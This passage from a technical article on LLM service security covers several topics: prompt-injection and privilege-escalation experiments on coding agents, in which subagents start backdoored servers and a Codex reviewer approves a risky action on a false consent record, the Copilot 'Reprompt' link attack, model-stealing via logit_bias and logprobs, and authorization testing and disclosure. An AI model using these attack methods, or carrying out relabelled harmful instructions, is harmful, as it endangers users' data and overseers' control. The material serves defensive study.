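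The label can affect whether a model follows a dangerous instruction. The researchers put a server with an obvious back door in a project, along with an instruction to start it. Codex, running GPT-5.5, found the instruction in a file, identified the danger and refused. A subagent that received the same request as a user message started the server.

The full experiment had 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a key or deleting a database. The researchers first tried three known attacks that leave the text labelled as tool output, making up to ten attempts per method. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi resisted all three attacks. Gemini CLI did worst, and one method achieved seven of the 13 goals against it. When the researchers used delegation to change the label, all six agents carried out all 13 goals.

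The paper's headline success rate of 97.3% counts only attempts in which the harness had already relabelled the text. Over all attempts, the rate ranged from 31.7% for Claude Code to 100% for Codex and averaged about 65% across the nine configurations tested. In a second attack, the outsider's text ended up in a subagent's system prompt. This worked in 80.3% of attempts when the harmful code was in a separate file. When the prompt stated the harmful behaviour openly, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of goal and configuration, none of them on Claude Code.

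Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code can also have a model review proposed actions before they run. With this review on, the three older attacks all failed, but relabelled text still achieved every goal. In one case, the Codex reviewer rated an action as high risk but approved it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had not approved it. The reviewer's rule was reasonable, but the harness had given it a false record of who had consented.

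He and colleagues blame the harness for losing track of where text came from. They don't test a fix, though their definition suggests one. They call it an escalation when

level assigned by the harness > level at which the text first entered

A harness could store the original level with the text and refuse to raise it, much as LiteLLM could have limited a key's routes to those its owner's role allowed. This would complicate delegation, since a subagent might ignore a task that arrived as tool output. The main agent may also reword the task, which makes its origin harder to trace. Asking the real user to confirm risky actions would avoid both problems but interrupt the user more often.

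### Limits on what the client can rewrite

Providers have restricted client-supplied history in several ways, although not always for security. The simplest is to refuse prefilled answers. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended ending a request with an unfinished assistant message for the model to continue. This helped force a format, but it also let a caller write the opening of an answer that the model might have declined to give. Some newer models reject such requests. In the Databricks forum thread *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn quotes the error from Claude Opus 4.7: "The conversation must end with a user message." Anthropic still accepts assistant messages earlier in the conversation, which the client can invent.

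A second method protects data that the server hands to the client for safekeeping. The server computes a short code, or tag, from the data and a secret key:

tag = f(secret key, data)

When the client returns the data and the tag, the server repeats the calculation. A client without the key can't produce the right tag for altered data. The server can also encrypt the data so that the client can't read it.

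Providers use methods like these for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's Responses API returns this reasoning encrypted by default, and the client sends it back with the next question. Google's *Thought signatures* tells developers to return Gemini's encrypted reasoning exactly as they received it, and Gemini 3 returns an error if it is missing when the model uses tools. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* gives better performance as the reason for this requirement, so the requirement is only weak evidence that Google is trying to stop forged histories.

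Someone who edited the part of a conversation that precedes a block of encrypted reasoning could get Claude to decrypt the block and print it, according to Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking*. The company says rivals use this to train their own models on Claude's reasoning. To prevent this, Anthropic began checking in 2026 that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are the same as when the model produced the block. If they have changed, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option. The check began with new accounts and covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

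On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. The tag alone wouldn't ensure this, because a block copied from a leaked transcript is unaltered and its tag is still valid. The account restriction is an ordinary ownership check, like the one Dana's service needs for `account_id`.

These checks protect the reasoning but don't establish that the rest of the conversation is true. A client could invent the first few turns, and the model's later reasoning would be tied to the invented version. A client can also omit the reasoning and edit the history freely. The developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, tells developers who delete secrets from a conversation to remove every reasoning block after the deletion. Claude then works without those blocks.

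The third option is to keep the history on the server. OpenAI lets developers send the identifier of a stored conversation or the previous response, so the request doesn't contain earlier turns that someone could alter. But that identifier needs an ownership check. Without one, a user could open another customer's conversation, as happened with Open WebUI's chat IDs. OpenAI offers stored history mainly as a convenience, and developers can still send the history themselves.

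### Prompts hidden in links

A search engine link can include the search itself, usually in a query parameter called `q`. Microsoft's Copilot assistant accepted prompts the same way. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that when someone clicked a link containing a prompt, Copilot immediately ran the prompt in that person's logged-in session. An attacker could therefore write a prompt and have the victim's Copilot carry it out.

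Copilot had a safeguard against sending data to outside addresses, but the security firm Varonis found wording that bypassed it (Windows Central, 2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2026, and Malwarebytes knew of no real attacks. Business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected, according to Varonis' *Reprompt*.

Copilot correctly identified the victim, who was entitled to ask about their own data, but it didn't confirm that the victim had chosen to ask. Web developers have long dealt with a similar flaw called cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in person's browser send a request they didn't intend. Sites usually prevent this by requiring proof that the request came from their own pages. A chatbot has a simpler fix: it can put the link's text in the message box and wait for the user to press "send".

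Varonis later found a similar attack, SearchLeak, in the business version's search feature. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, one click could expose emails, calendar entries and company files. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it as CVE-2026-42824. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes another crafted-link flaw that Varonis found in both versions and Microsoft patched the same year. Three such cases in one year suggest that Microsoft was fixing individual attacks without stopping links from starting prompts.

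### How two settings reveal a model's scores

Two numeric settings let callers work out part of a commercial model, even though such settings seem safer than text because a server can check their range exactly.

To choose its next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. There may be 100,000 of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores, written z, into probabilities:

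p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … )

The `logit_bias` setting adds a number, from −100 to 100 in OpenAI's API, to the scores of chosen tokens before this step. Developers can use it to ban a word or to steer the model towards "yes" or "no". The `logprobs` setting returns the logarithms of the probabilities. With `top_logprobs`, a caller can also see up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position.

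An unlikely token doesn't normally appear in that short list, but a large bias pushes it in. Suppose a caller adds a bias B to token i and compares it with a reference token, one that is likely anyway. Let S′ be the logarithm of the bottom line of the fraction after the bias. The two results are:

logp′_i = z_i + B − S′

logp′_ref = z_ref − S′

The caller doesn't know S′, but it is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

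z_i − z_ref = (logp′_i − logp′_ref) − B

For example, with a bias of 20, the API might return −0.01 for token i and −5.01 for the reference. The difference is 5, and subtracting the bias gives token i's original score relative to the reference, −15. The caller can therefore recover this score even though token i was about three million times less likely than the reference without the bias. Repeating this for other tokens recovers the whole list of scores, up to a constant.

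### From scores to the model's hidden width

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used such scores to find a model's hidden width, h. This is the number of values in the model's internal summary of the text just before it scores the tokens. Companies often keep it secret because it can help outsiders estimate the model's total size.

The last layer of the model multiplies those h values by a fixed table of weights, W, to produce all the scores:

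z = W × (the h hidden values)

A list of 100,000 scores may therefore depend on only a few thousand numbers. If a model had two hidden values and three tokens, each list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, all on the same flat sheet. Someone who collected enough points could see that the sheet had two dimensions without knowing anything else about the model.

For a real model, the caller collects scores for many prompts and puts them in a matrix. The rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions in the data, rises with each new prompt until it reaches h. It then stops rising because every further list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. The same is true of scores measured relative to a reference token, since those differences depend on the same h values.

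Rounding errors blur the result, so the researchers measured how much each direction contributed and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. Their method gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose official width is 768, and they found the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

The attack requires scores for only slightly more than h tokens, not the whole vocabulary, on each of slightly more than h prompts. For a width h of 2,048, that is about 4.2 million scores. OpenAI's API at the time returned five logprobs per query, four new scores and the reference, so a caller needed roughly a million very short, cheap queries.

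With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

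OpenAI confirmed all five widths. The researchers recovered the last layers of ada and babbage in mathematically transformed form, and later deleted the data. They saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layers and no obvious way to extend the method to deeper ones. The result mattered more for showing that ordinary settings could expose exact facts about a commercial model.

### Restricting the combination

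Each setting has legitimate uses, so Carlini and colleagues suggested allowing either one but refusing requests that use both. Validation therefore has to check the two fields together. OpenAI had already done something similar in 2023, when it stopped callers from combining `logprobs` with `echo`, which returned the prompt along with the answer.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers reported the attack. OpenAI stopped `logit_bias` from affecting the top logprobs it returned, so callers could no longer read a biased token's score directly. The attack then needed more queries but was still possible, because a caller can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, and the bias needed shows how far the token's score was below the top one. The best such method in the paper took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the caller could see logprobs.

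Finlayson and colleagues (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They thought OpenAI was relying on the remaining attack being slow, and they showed how to speed it up. After some initial work, the number of queries needed for each list of scores grew with the model's hidden width instead of its much larger vocabulary size. They thought removing `logit_bias` would be effective but would hurt developers. Carlini and colleagues proposed replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve one of its main uses.

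Later research targeted more sensitive information. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses logprobs to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as the instructions a company gives its chatbot. A caller who can see only the most likely token's logprob can still use `logit_bias` to work out the others. Hidden prompts belong to the provider's customers, so a provider that tolerates the leak also puts its customers' secrets at risk.

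*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) describes a different defence, which changes the scores slightly to disrupt the rank calculation. Carlini and colleagues had also considered adding noise, but warned that it could make models less useful. They also suggested adding decoy dimensions, and illustrated this by making GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 dimensions wide.

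Many providers still offer logprobs. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists limits of 20 tokens for Gemini and DeepSeek, and five for Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI's current reference includes `logprobs` and `logit_bias`, but support varies by model.

Other sampling settings may also leak scores. Carlini and colleagues name temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and `top_k`, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens. Anthropic removed both from its Python library in 2026, describing them as long deprecated. Like any client-side check, this removal wouldn't stop an attacker by itself.

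### Authorization failure or weakened safeguard?

A role or sampling setting causes an authorization failure if the caller wasn't entitled to use the value, or if the service acted without the consent it needed. If the caller was entitled to use it and the model then behaved less safely, the setting has weakened a safeguard. The cases divide roughly as follows:

| Case | Was the value or action authorized? | Type of fault |
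|---|---|---|
| A customer's client adds a system message | No, that role belongs to the company | Authorization failure |
| A developer invents an assistant message | Yes | Weakened safeguard at most |
| A link starts a prompt in a victim's session | The victim could ask, but didn't choose to | Authorization failure |
| A subagent follows a file's text as the user's request | No, but only the model's training stood in the way | Weakened safeguard |
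| A reviewer approves an action because of that label | No | Authorization failure |
| A caller combined `logit_bias` and `logprobs` in 2024 | Yes, OpenAI allowed both | Information leak |

Security researchers could dispute several of these rows, especially those about roles. He et al. call their attack "privilege escalation", which normally means gaining rights one shouldn't have. By their definition, escalation occurs as soon as the text gets a higher label, even if the model ignores it. But if Zhou et al. are right that models have no enforcement point between roles, a higher label grants no right and only makes the model more likely to comply. The term is easier to defend for the reviewer, whose approval decides whether a command runs.

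The category can also change when a provider changes its rules. Anthropic's API once allowed callers to edit the history before a reasoning block, but doing so on its newest models produces an error. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes two different error messages for logprobs. One reads "You are not allowed to request logprobs from this model", which implies a permission restriction, and the other describes logprobs as unsupported on reasoning models, which implies a missing feature. The distinction matters to anyone reporting a flaw, because bug bounty programmes often have separate rules for model behaviour.

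## How these flaws are found

Anyone who reports an authorization flaw has to show that the server allowed a request it should have refused. The simplest way is to open two accounts and try to access one from the other. The tester owns both accounts, so the test need not expose any real customer's data.

### The two-account test

Call the accounts A and B. The test has six steps:

1. *Record.* Use every feature of the service as A and save the requests that the client sends.
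2. *Check the baseline.* Send each request again as A. If it no longer works, a refusal for B would prove nothing.
3. *Swap the credential.* Send A's request with B's credential and leave everything else alone. The server should refuse anything private to A.
4. *Change one field at a time.* Start from a request that works for B and change a single value.
5. *Compare.* Look at the status code, the returned data and any side effects, such as changes to A's records.
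6. *Restore.* Undo any changes before the next test.

Suppose the company behind Dana's assistant tests its own service, with account 90 as A and account 91 as B. In step 4, the testers make these changes to B's normal chat request:

| Field | New value | Evidence of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| `account_id` | 90 | The answer contains text that only account 90 holds |
| `model` | A model outside B's plan | The usage record shows that this model ran |
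| `role` | `system` | B's text reaches the model labelled as the company's |
| `api_base` | A server the testers run | That server records a connection |
| `skip_filter` | `true` | A harmless test phrase that the filter normally blocks gets through |

To check the `model` and `role` parameters, the testers need the company's logs, because an answer is poor evidence of which model wrote it or how the service labelled the input.

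Changing one field at a time matters because a server can refuse a request for reasons unrelated to authorization. If testers changed `account_id` to 90 and also misspelled the model's name, the server might reject the request because of the misspelling, and they could wrongly conclude that account 90 was protected.

Status codes can mislead in both directions. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2026) describes a Norwegian child benefit system that returned code 200, meaning success, to a caller who hadn't logged in. The paper's tool reported a missing login check, but the reply contained a message in Norwegian that the operation had failed. *BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite example of an employee management program that answered a forbidden request with a redirect and no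 clear sign of success.

Testers therefore also have to check what happened to A's data, particularly after requests that change something. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) examined 84 confirmed flaws from the bug bounty platform HackerOne. In 41.7% of them, a user could act on another user's record, for instance by deleting it. A test that replayed only requests for reading data would miss these. Kaur works at an API security firm's research lab and started from the most upvoted public reports, so the share may differ elsewhere.

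The order of the steps also matters. In one experiment, an AI agent deleted a passkey (a stored login credential) as its owner, then tried to delete the same passkey as another user. The passkey was already gone, so the second attempt didn't test the server's authorization check. Testers can avoid this by creating a new record for each attempt.

Testers can't find every flaw with two ordinary accounts. In 11.9% of Kaur's cases, a user gained access reserved for an administrator. Testers can look for this kind of flaw by recording an administrator's requests and replaying them as an ordinary user. They also need to know who is meant to have access, because the server should let B open A's chat if A has shared it with B.

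### Repeated trials and marker text

Each test of an ordinary web application usually takes only one request, because the server either returns the record or doesn't. A chat assistant with the same flaw may decline to answer, or answer too vaguely to show whose data it has, so Praetorian sent its prompt five times for each account number.

Suppose a flaw shows itself in a single trial with probability p. It stays hidden in one trial with probability 1 − p and, if the trials are independent, in all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

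1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent trial has a 40% chance of revealing the flaw, the chance that at least one of five trials reveals it is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. If the chance per trial is 10%, five trials would reveal the flaw only 41% of the time, and the tester would need 29 trials to reach 95%.

Nobody knows p in advance, and it depends on the wording of the prompt. The assistant declined Praetorian's direct requests, so repeating one many times might never have exposed the flaw. Testers need to vary the prompt as well as repeat it.

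A positive result can also be wrong, because a model may invent plausible "earlier conversations". Testers can rule this out by planting a marker in account A, such as a random twenty-character order code. If the code appears in B's answer, the model must have received it from A's data. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), a study of 46 flaws in ordinary web applications, uses the same kind of marker and requires an exact match. The researchers rejected the common alternative, measuring how similar two responses are, because it causes false alarms. Measuring similarity would probably work even worse for a chat assistant, whose answers to the same question vary.

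The marker must never appear in B's prompts, or the model could repeat it from there. Asking for exact codes or reference numbers also helps, since a model summarising a conversation may leave them out. Even then, the absence of the marker is much weaker evidence than its presence.

Markers also work for testing changes. In the same study, the tester acts as the attacker to write a marker into the victim's record, looks for it in the database, and then reads the record again through the application as the victim.

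A company testing its own service can avoid most of the uncertainty by inspecting the text its application sends to the model. If that text contains account 90's marker when B is the caller, one trial is enough to confirm the flaw, whatever the model answers.

### Finding fields that the client never sends

Recorded traffic contains only the fields that the official client uses. An ordinary Open WebUI client does not need to send `bypass_filter`, for example, so a tester who only watched its traffic could easily miss that parameter.

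Many services publish a schema, a machine-readable list of their endpoints and the fields each one accepts, often in the OpenAPI format. A tester can compare the schema with the recorded traffic to find extra fields to try. FastAPI normally generates the schema from the same function signatures that decide which fields a caller can set, so the schema may list an input that a developer exposed by accident.

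With the source code, testers can also trace where each request-handling function gets its inputs. An input meant for internal calls, like Dana's `skip_filter`, needs attention if the framework can fill it from a request.

Comparing endpoints that write to the same record can also reveal these flaws. The security firm STAR Labs did this with LiteLLM and reported in *Race Against The Patch* that the endpoint for creating users stopped non-administrators from assigning administrator roles, while `/user/update` had no such check.

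Patches are another good place to look because they show which fields the developers consider dangerous. STAR Labs had Anthropic's Claude Opus audit a LiteLLM patch and found that the patch's new permission check examined one top-level field but missed a related field that users could nest inside `metadata`.

### Confirming a connection with a listener

Testers need different evidence for an address field because the server may connect to the address without returning anything from it. They can run a small server, called a listener, that logs every incoming connection, then put its address in the field and check the log.

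Escape nearly reported a false positive when it tested LiteLLM's document upload endpoint. It first entered the address of a cloud metadata service, and the gateway hung for five seconds, as it might while waiting for an unresponsive machine, but the request had failed validation before the gateway tried to fetch anything. A later, valid request produced a line in the listener's log, which proved that the endpoint was vulnerable.

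Another endpoint, for testing connections to outside tools, returned connection errors that also looked promising. The listener never received any traffic from it, so Escape dropped the finding.

An empty log doesn't prove that the service made no request, because a firewall might have stopped the request from reaching the listener. A connection to a public listener doesn't show that the service will also contact private addresses. Escape tested this separately, relying on error messages that named the private address the gateway had failed to reach.

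### How well automated tools perform

Several research groups have measured how much of this work software can do by itself. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, had AI agents read source code. Dharmaadi and Sahin, with their colleagues, built fuzzers, which send large numbers of varied requests to a running application. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, asked AI agents to find flaws in how a running application enforced its rules.

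| Study | Targets | Result | False reports | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duarte and colleagues | 30 known flaws in 25 applications | 19 found | About half of all reports | Median of $44 per application |
| Dharmaadi and colleagues | 20 applications with 17 known flaws | 16 known and 26 new flaws found | At least 11 | Up to 48 hours per application |
| Sahin and colleagues | 52 APIs | Over 300 security faults on 36 of them, but no missing authorization check | No overall rate | One hour per main run |
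| Yang and colleagues | 132 known flaws | Best agent succeeded in 23% of attempts | No overall rate | Up to $5 and 20 minutes per attempt |

Duarte and colleagues also ran two popular code scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep. Neither found any of the 30 flaws, although Semgrep reported 6,398 other possible problems. These scanners look for code that is wrong in any program, such as a database command that includes unchecked input. Code that fetches an invoice by its number is wrong only if invoices are private in that application, and a general rule can't express that.

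An AI agent told only to audit the code found three of the flaws. It could take up to 200 steps but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it judged the audit complete. The same model found 19 flaws when the researchers' software listed every route and assigned an agent to each one. Each agent had to state what its route should guarantee, then describe a request that would break that guarantee. Most of the improvement came from covering every route.

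The drawback of the route-by-route method is that it leaves people many reports to check, about 77 per application. A second model confirmed 51% of those it sampled, and a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample. The unguided agent made only about six reports per application, and the second model confirmed 74% of them. Stronger models may miss fewer flaws. Claude Sonnet 5 found 22 of the 27 flaws whose routes were on the list, while MiniMax-2.5, the model used in the main test, found 19.

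Running the tool several times finds only slightly more flaws than running it once. On eight of the smaller applications, a single run found 68% of the flaws on average, and five runs found 75%. Five independent trials at the single-run rate would have found more than 99%. On six of the eight applications, the tool gave the same answer every time. The formula for independent trials has to be applied to each flaw separately, because each has its own probability of being found, and for some flaws that probability is zero.

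The fuzzers have other limitations. Dharmaadi and colleagues' tool monitors the application's database commands and reports a flaw if an identifier it altered appears in a command that changes data. This can catch changes that don't show up in the reply. But it can't detect unauthorized reading, so it would miss flaws like those in Meta AI and McHire. It also raises false alarms when numbers match by coincidence. In one online shop, the fuzzer set an unrelated field to 1 and then found a 1 in a command about customer 1. A random marker would avoid such coincidences, but an identifier has to match an existing record, so it often can't be random.

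Sahin and colleagues found over 300 faults, but the total is less impressive because about two-thirds were error messages that revealed internal details or endpoints that seemed hidden. Only 15 of the 36 APIs had logins configured, so there may have been few authorization flaws to find. The fuzzer also found no missing authorization checks in eight practice APIs built to be insecure, although an earlier experiment had found one. The researchers suspect that it sometimes changed its test users' login details and locked itself out.

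The AI agents that Yang and colleagues tested didn't work out who should be denied access to what in about 35% of failed attempts, the most common cause of failure. In another 14%, the agent misjudged a result, for example by treating a 200 status code as success when the page displayed "unauthorized". Access to the source code raised the average success rate from 11% to 18%.

The researchers had removed product names so that the agents couldn't rely on published advisories. When they restored the names for 20 of the flaws, the agents' success rate rose from 21% to 41%. The lower figure is a better guide to how well agents would find new flaws, although real testers usually know which product they are testing and can use their knowledge of its design.

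Giving the models more time and money made little difference. When the researchers retried ten unsolved flaws with limits of an hour and $50 per attempt, eight of 160 planned attempts succeeded. But the provider's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, so these results don't show what the strongest current models can do.

### AI-assisted discoveries in AI products

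Security firms have used AI models to find new flaws in real AI products, usually with people choosing where to look. Wiz's researchers used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source for places where user input reached code that could execute it. Shriki describes the flaws they found, including the custom guardrail flaw covered earlier and one in the login check for MCP tools (CVE-2026-59822).

The MCP check accepted both LiteLLM's own keys and tokens for outside services such as GitHub. The gateway treated any token that wasn't a valid LiteLLM key as one for an outside service and let the request through without checking that it was one, so any text worked as a token. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways, and LiteLLM has patched it. This was one search of one program by a company that sells cloud security products, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

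The firm Hacktron, which sells AI-run security testing, has published some of its costs. Hacktron's *why mythos doesnt matter for us* compares eight models on two known flaws. These are three of them:

| Model | Average cost per scan | Findings per scan | Runs that found flaw A | Runs that found flaw B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $122 | 1,120 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $79 | 260 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
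| Gemini 3.1 Flash | $3.70 | 264 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The cheapest of these three models did best, but two flaws are too few to rank models in general, and the result may depend on how Hacktron's software uses the models. A person or another program also has to sort through hundreds of findings to pick out the real flaws.

Turning a flaw into a working attack can cost far more than scanning for it. Hacktron's chief technology officer spent $2,283 and about a week getting Claude Opus to build an attack on a web browser, according to Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*. That attack exploited a memory error, not an unchecked request parameter.

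Hacktron's best-known result also involved a memory error. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) explain how they got from OpenAI's public forum into employees' ChatGPT accounts in less than 72 hours. They suspected that the forum's shared login could lead to other OpenAI services. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to examine an image library the forum software used, and it found that the installed version lacked some security fixes. The researchers combined this with a mistake in OpenAI's single sign-on. OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side of the problem.

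A penetration test done by people, who attack a system with its owner's permission, costs $10,000 to $20,000 on average, according to *Shell or Nothing* (2025). *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that its AI agent, ARTEMIS, costs $18 or $59 an hour, depending on the setup. ARTEMIS produced more false positives than the human testers. In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025), a separate agent tests each suspected flaw to reduce such errors. Running that system on a set of practice challenges cost $21.38 in total, with a median of about 12 cents per challenge. These prices are for general security testing and exclude the time people spend checking the results.

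### What prompt tests and schema scanners miss

Many companies red team their chatbots with hostile prompts. Testers who send every prompt from one account and never change the other request fields will miss a flaw like the one Praetorian found. The application keeps loading the tester's own history, so the model never receives another user's conversation and can't reveal it, however the prompt is worded.

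Testing only the request fields misses identifiers that a caller puts in the prompt. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) cites a public chatbot that turned plain-language requests into searches of an internal order system. Outside users had no direct access to that system, but the model could pass along an order number from their prompts. Testers therefore need to try user A's identifiers in user B's prompts as well as in user B's request fields.

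Automated scanners that work from a schema often use only one account, which makes it hard for them to detect when changing an identifier gives unauthorized access. *AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) describes a scanner that uses at least two accounts. The scanner found every unauthorized read planted in an artificial recruitment API modelled partly on McHire, and it raised no false alarms on a corrected version. Real applications are harder to test because their access rules are more complicated and nobody has a list of their flaws.

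An OpenAPI schema doesn't describe who may use each field, so a scanner has to infer this even when it tests with several accounts. The scanner can also miss fields that the schema leaves out, such as the route permissions that users could nest inside LiteLLM's `metadata`.

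## Disclosure, patching and exploitation

A tester who finds one of these flaws in another company's product normally tells that company privately and publishes nothing until there is a fix. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, and it usually goes like this:

1. *Report.* The finder sends the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) the steps needed to reproduce the flaw.
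2. *Fix.* The vendor confirms the flaw and changes the code.
3. *Release.* A company that hosts the service updates its own servers. A project whose users run the software themselves publishes a new version for them to install.
4. *Advisory.* The vendor describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. An organisation with the right to assign CVE numbers gives it one, so that databases and scanners can refer to it.
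5. *Details.* The finder publishes a technical account.

Meta's fix for Meta AI protected every user at once because they all used Meta's servers. A new version of LiteLLM or Open WebUI protects only the operators who install it. Many operators learn from the advisory that they need to upgrade, but attackers can read it too.

Users of a hosted service may not learn about a flaw until long after the company fixes it. According to the AI Incident Database, Meta fixed its flaw in January 2025, but the first press reports appeared in mid-July.

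### From report to fix

Four of the cases described earlier have usable dates:

| Product | Who installs the fix | Reported | Fixed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI (`bypass_filter`) | Each operator | One day before the fix | March 2026 | 1 day |
| McHire | Paradox.ai | 30 June 2025 | 30 June 2025, confirmed 1 July | Same day |
| Meta AI | Meta | 26 December 2024 | 24 January 2025 | 29 days |
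| LiteLLM (three flaws) | Each operator | 19 February 2026 | 25 April 2026 | 65 days |

The Open WebUI report was easy to act on because it identified the faulty lines and included a script that demonstrated the flaw, according to GCVE's copy of the advisory. The title labels the report "AI-ASSISTED". The developers needed to make only a small change, but they did not publish the advisory until 14 May, at least six weeks after releasing the fix. The delay gave operators time to upgrade before attackers could learn of the flaw from the advisory, but operators who upgrade only for security reasons had no reason to hurry.

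How long the McHire fix took depends on which event is counted. Carroll and Curry wrote to Paradox.ai and McDonald's at 5:46 pm, and the weak password stopped working within two hours, according to ian.sh. Paradox.ai confirmed the complete fix at 10:18 pm the next day, half an hour after the researchers asked for an update, so the work may have been finished much earlier. The company's *Responsible Security Update* gives the time as "a few hours". McDonald's said the problem was resolved the same day, according to Communications of the ACM.

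The researchers found no published security contact for reporting the flaw, so they had to email people at Paradox.ai until they reached someone who could help. The company later added a security address and announced a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

Paradox.ai also says its records show that only the researchers used the test account. This does not rule out misuse by others, because people with other McHire accounts could also have exploited the unchecked `lead_id`.

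Meta paid Hodkasia $10,000 for his report. The dates come from him, according to TechCrunch.

These four cases can't show how quickly AI companies usually fix such flaws. Finders normally publish after a fix, so the cases don't include reports that a vendor ignored or is still working on. The fixes also required different work. Open WebUI's developers removed one input from two functions, while BerriAI had to repair several endpoints and replace a sandbox. Fix dates aren't equivalent either, since a hosted service is safe once the vendor fixes it, but a self-hosted one is safe only after its operator upgrades.

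### Why LiteLLM took 65 days

Obsidian Security reported its three LiteLLM flaws by email, as BerriAI's policy asked, and also through Huntr, a bug bounty platform. The fixes arrived in pieces:

| Date in 2026 | Change | What an ordinary user could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | None yet | Run code on the server directly |
| 24 February | BerriAI requires administrator rights to save or test guardrail code | Become an administrator, then run code |
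| 9 April | Ordinary users can no longer set `allowed_routes` when creating or updating a key | Set it through other endpoints |
| 10 April | BerriAI adds the check on the role field to its code | Reach other administrator endpoints |
| 22 April | Version 1.83.10 includes the role check and the new guardrail sandbox | Still reach other administrator endpoints |
| 25 April | Version 1.83.14 closes the remaining ways to set `allowed_routes` | None of the reported attacks |

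The first patch came five days after the report and blocked the shortest attack, but it only added a step for the attacker.

BerriAI fixed neither of the two authorization flaws for 44 days, from 24 February until 9 April, when it added the first `allowed_routes` fix. Obsidian Security opened a public GitHub issue on 26 February to ask whether its email had arrived, and asked again on 1 April because it had received no response.

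BerriAI may not have overlooked the email. The early guardrail patch could have been a response to it or to X41 D-Sec's separate report of a related flaw. BerriAI was also dealing with a serious incident in March, when attackers compromised the LiteLLM packages that developers download. Still, a prompt reply would have told Obsidian Security whether anyone was working on the other two flaws.

BerriAI now promises to answer security reports sent through GitHub within five business days, according to Dholakia and Jaffer. Under that rule, Obsidian Security would have had an answer by 26 February, the day it opened its public issue.

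CVE-2026-40217, for the guardrail flaw, appeared on 10 April, 12 days before operators could install a stable version with the complete fix. On 6 May, Obsidian Security asked BerriAI for CVE numbers for the two authorization flaws. It received no reply and turned to VulnCheck on 20 May, almost four weeks after the last fix. Until then, scanners that look for CVE numbers could not have warned operators about either flaw. Obsidian Security published its account on 11 June.

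### Racing the patches

During the same months, STAR Labs was looking for flaws in LiteLLM to prepare for Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for breaking into products using flaws the vendor hasn't fixed. Contestants therefore have a reason to delay reporting flaws to the vendor.

The team built attacks on four successive versions, and each attack remained useful for about 4 to 14 days. One relied on the same role flaw that Obsidian Security had reported in February. Two teams found that flaw within a few months, so an attacker could have found it too.

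STAR Labs attributes the quick patches to BerriAI's new release process, a general effort to harden the product, and reports from other researchers. But in an open-source project, anyone can read a fix as soon as the developers add it to the public code, which may be before operators can install it. Version 1.83.7, which STAR Labs dates to 19 April, still lacked the role check that BerriAI had added to the code on 10 April.

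STAR Labs' last attack shows another way a fix can be incomplete. On 13 April, BerriAI stopped callers from naming a server secret in the logging settings of a model request. But users could still name one in logging settings stored with an access key, and the gateway looked up the secret when someone used the key. The next fix rejected these names when users tried to store them.

That fix was missing from the build used at the contest, 1.83.14-stable.patch.3, although STAR Labs dates the build several days later. So a higher version number doesn't guarantee that a build includes every earlier fix. STAR Labs dates the release of 1.83.14 to 2 May, a week later than Obsidian Security does. If STAR Labs is right, the fix came 72 days after the report.

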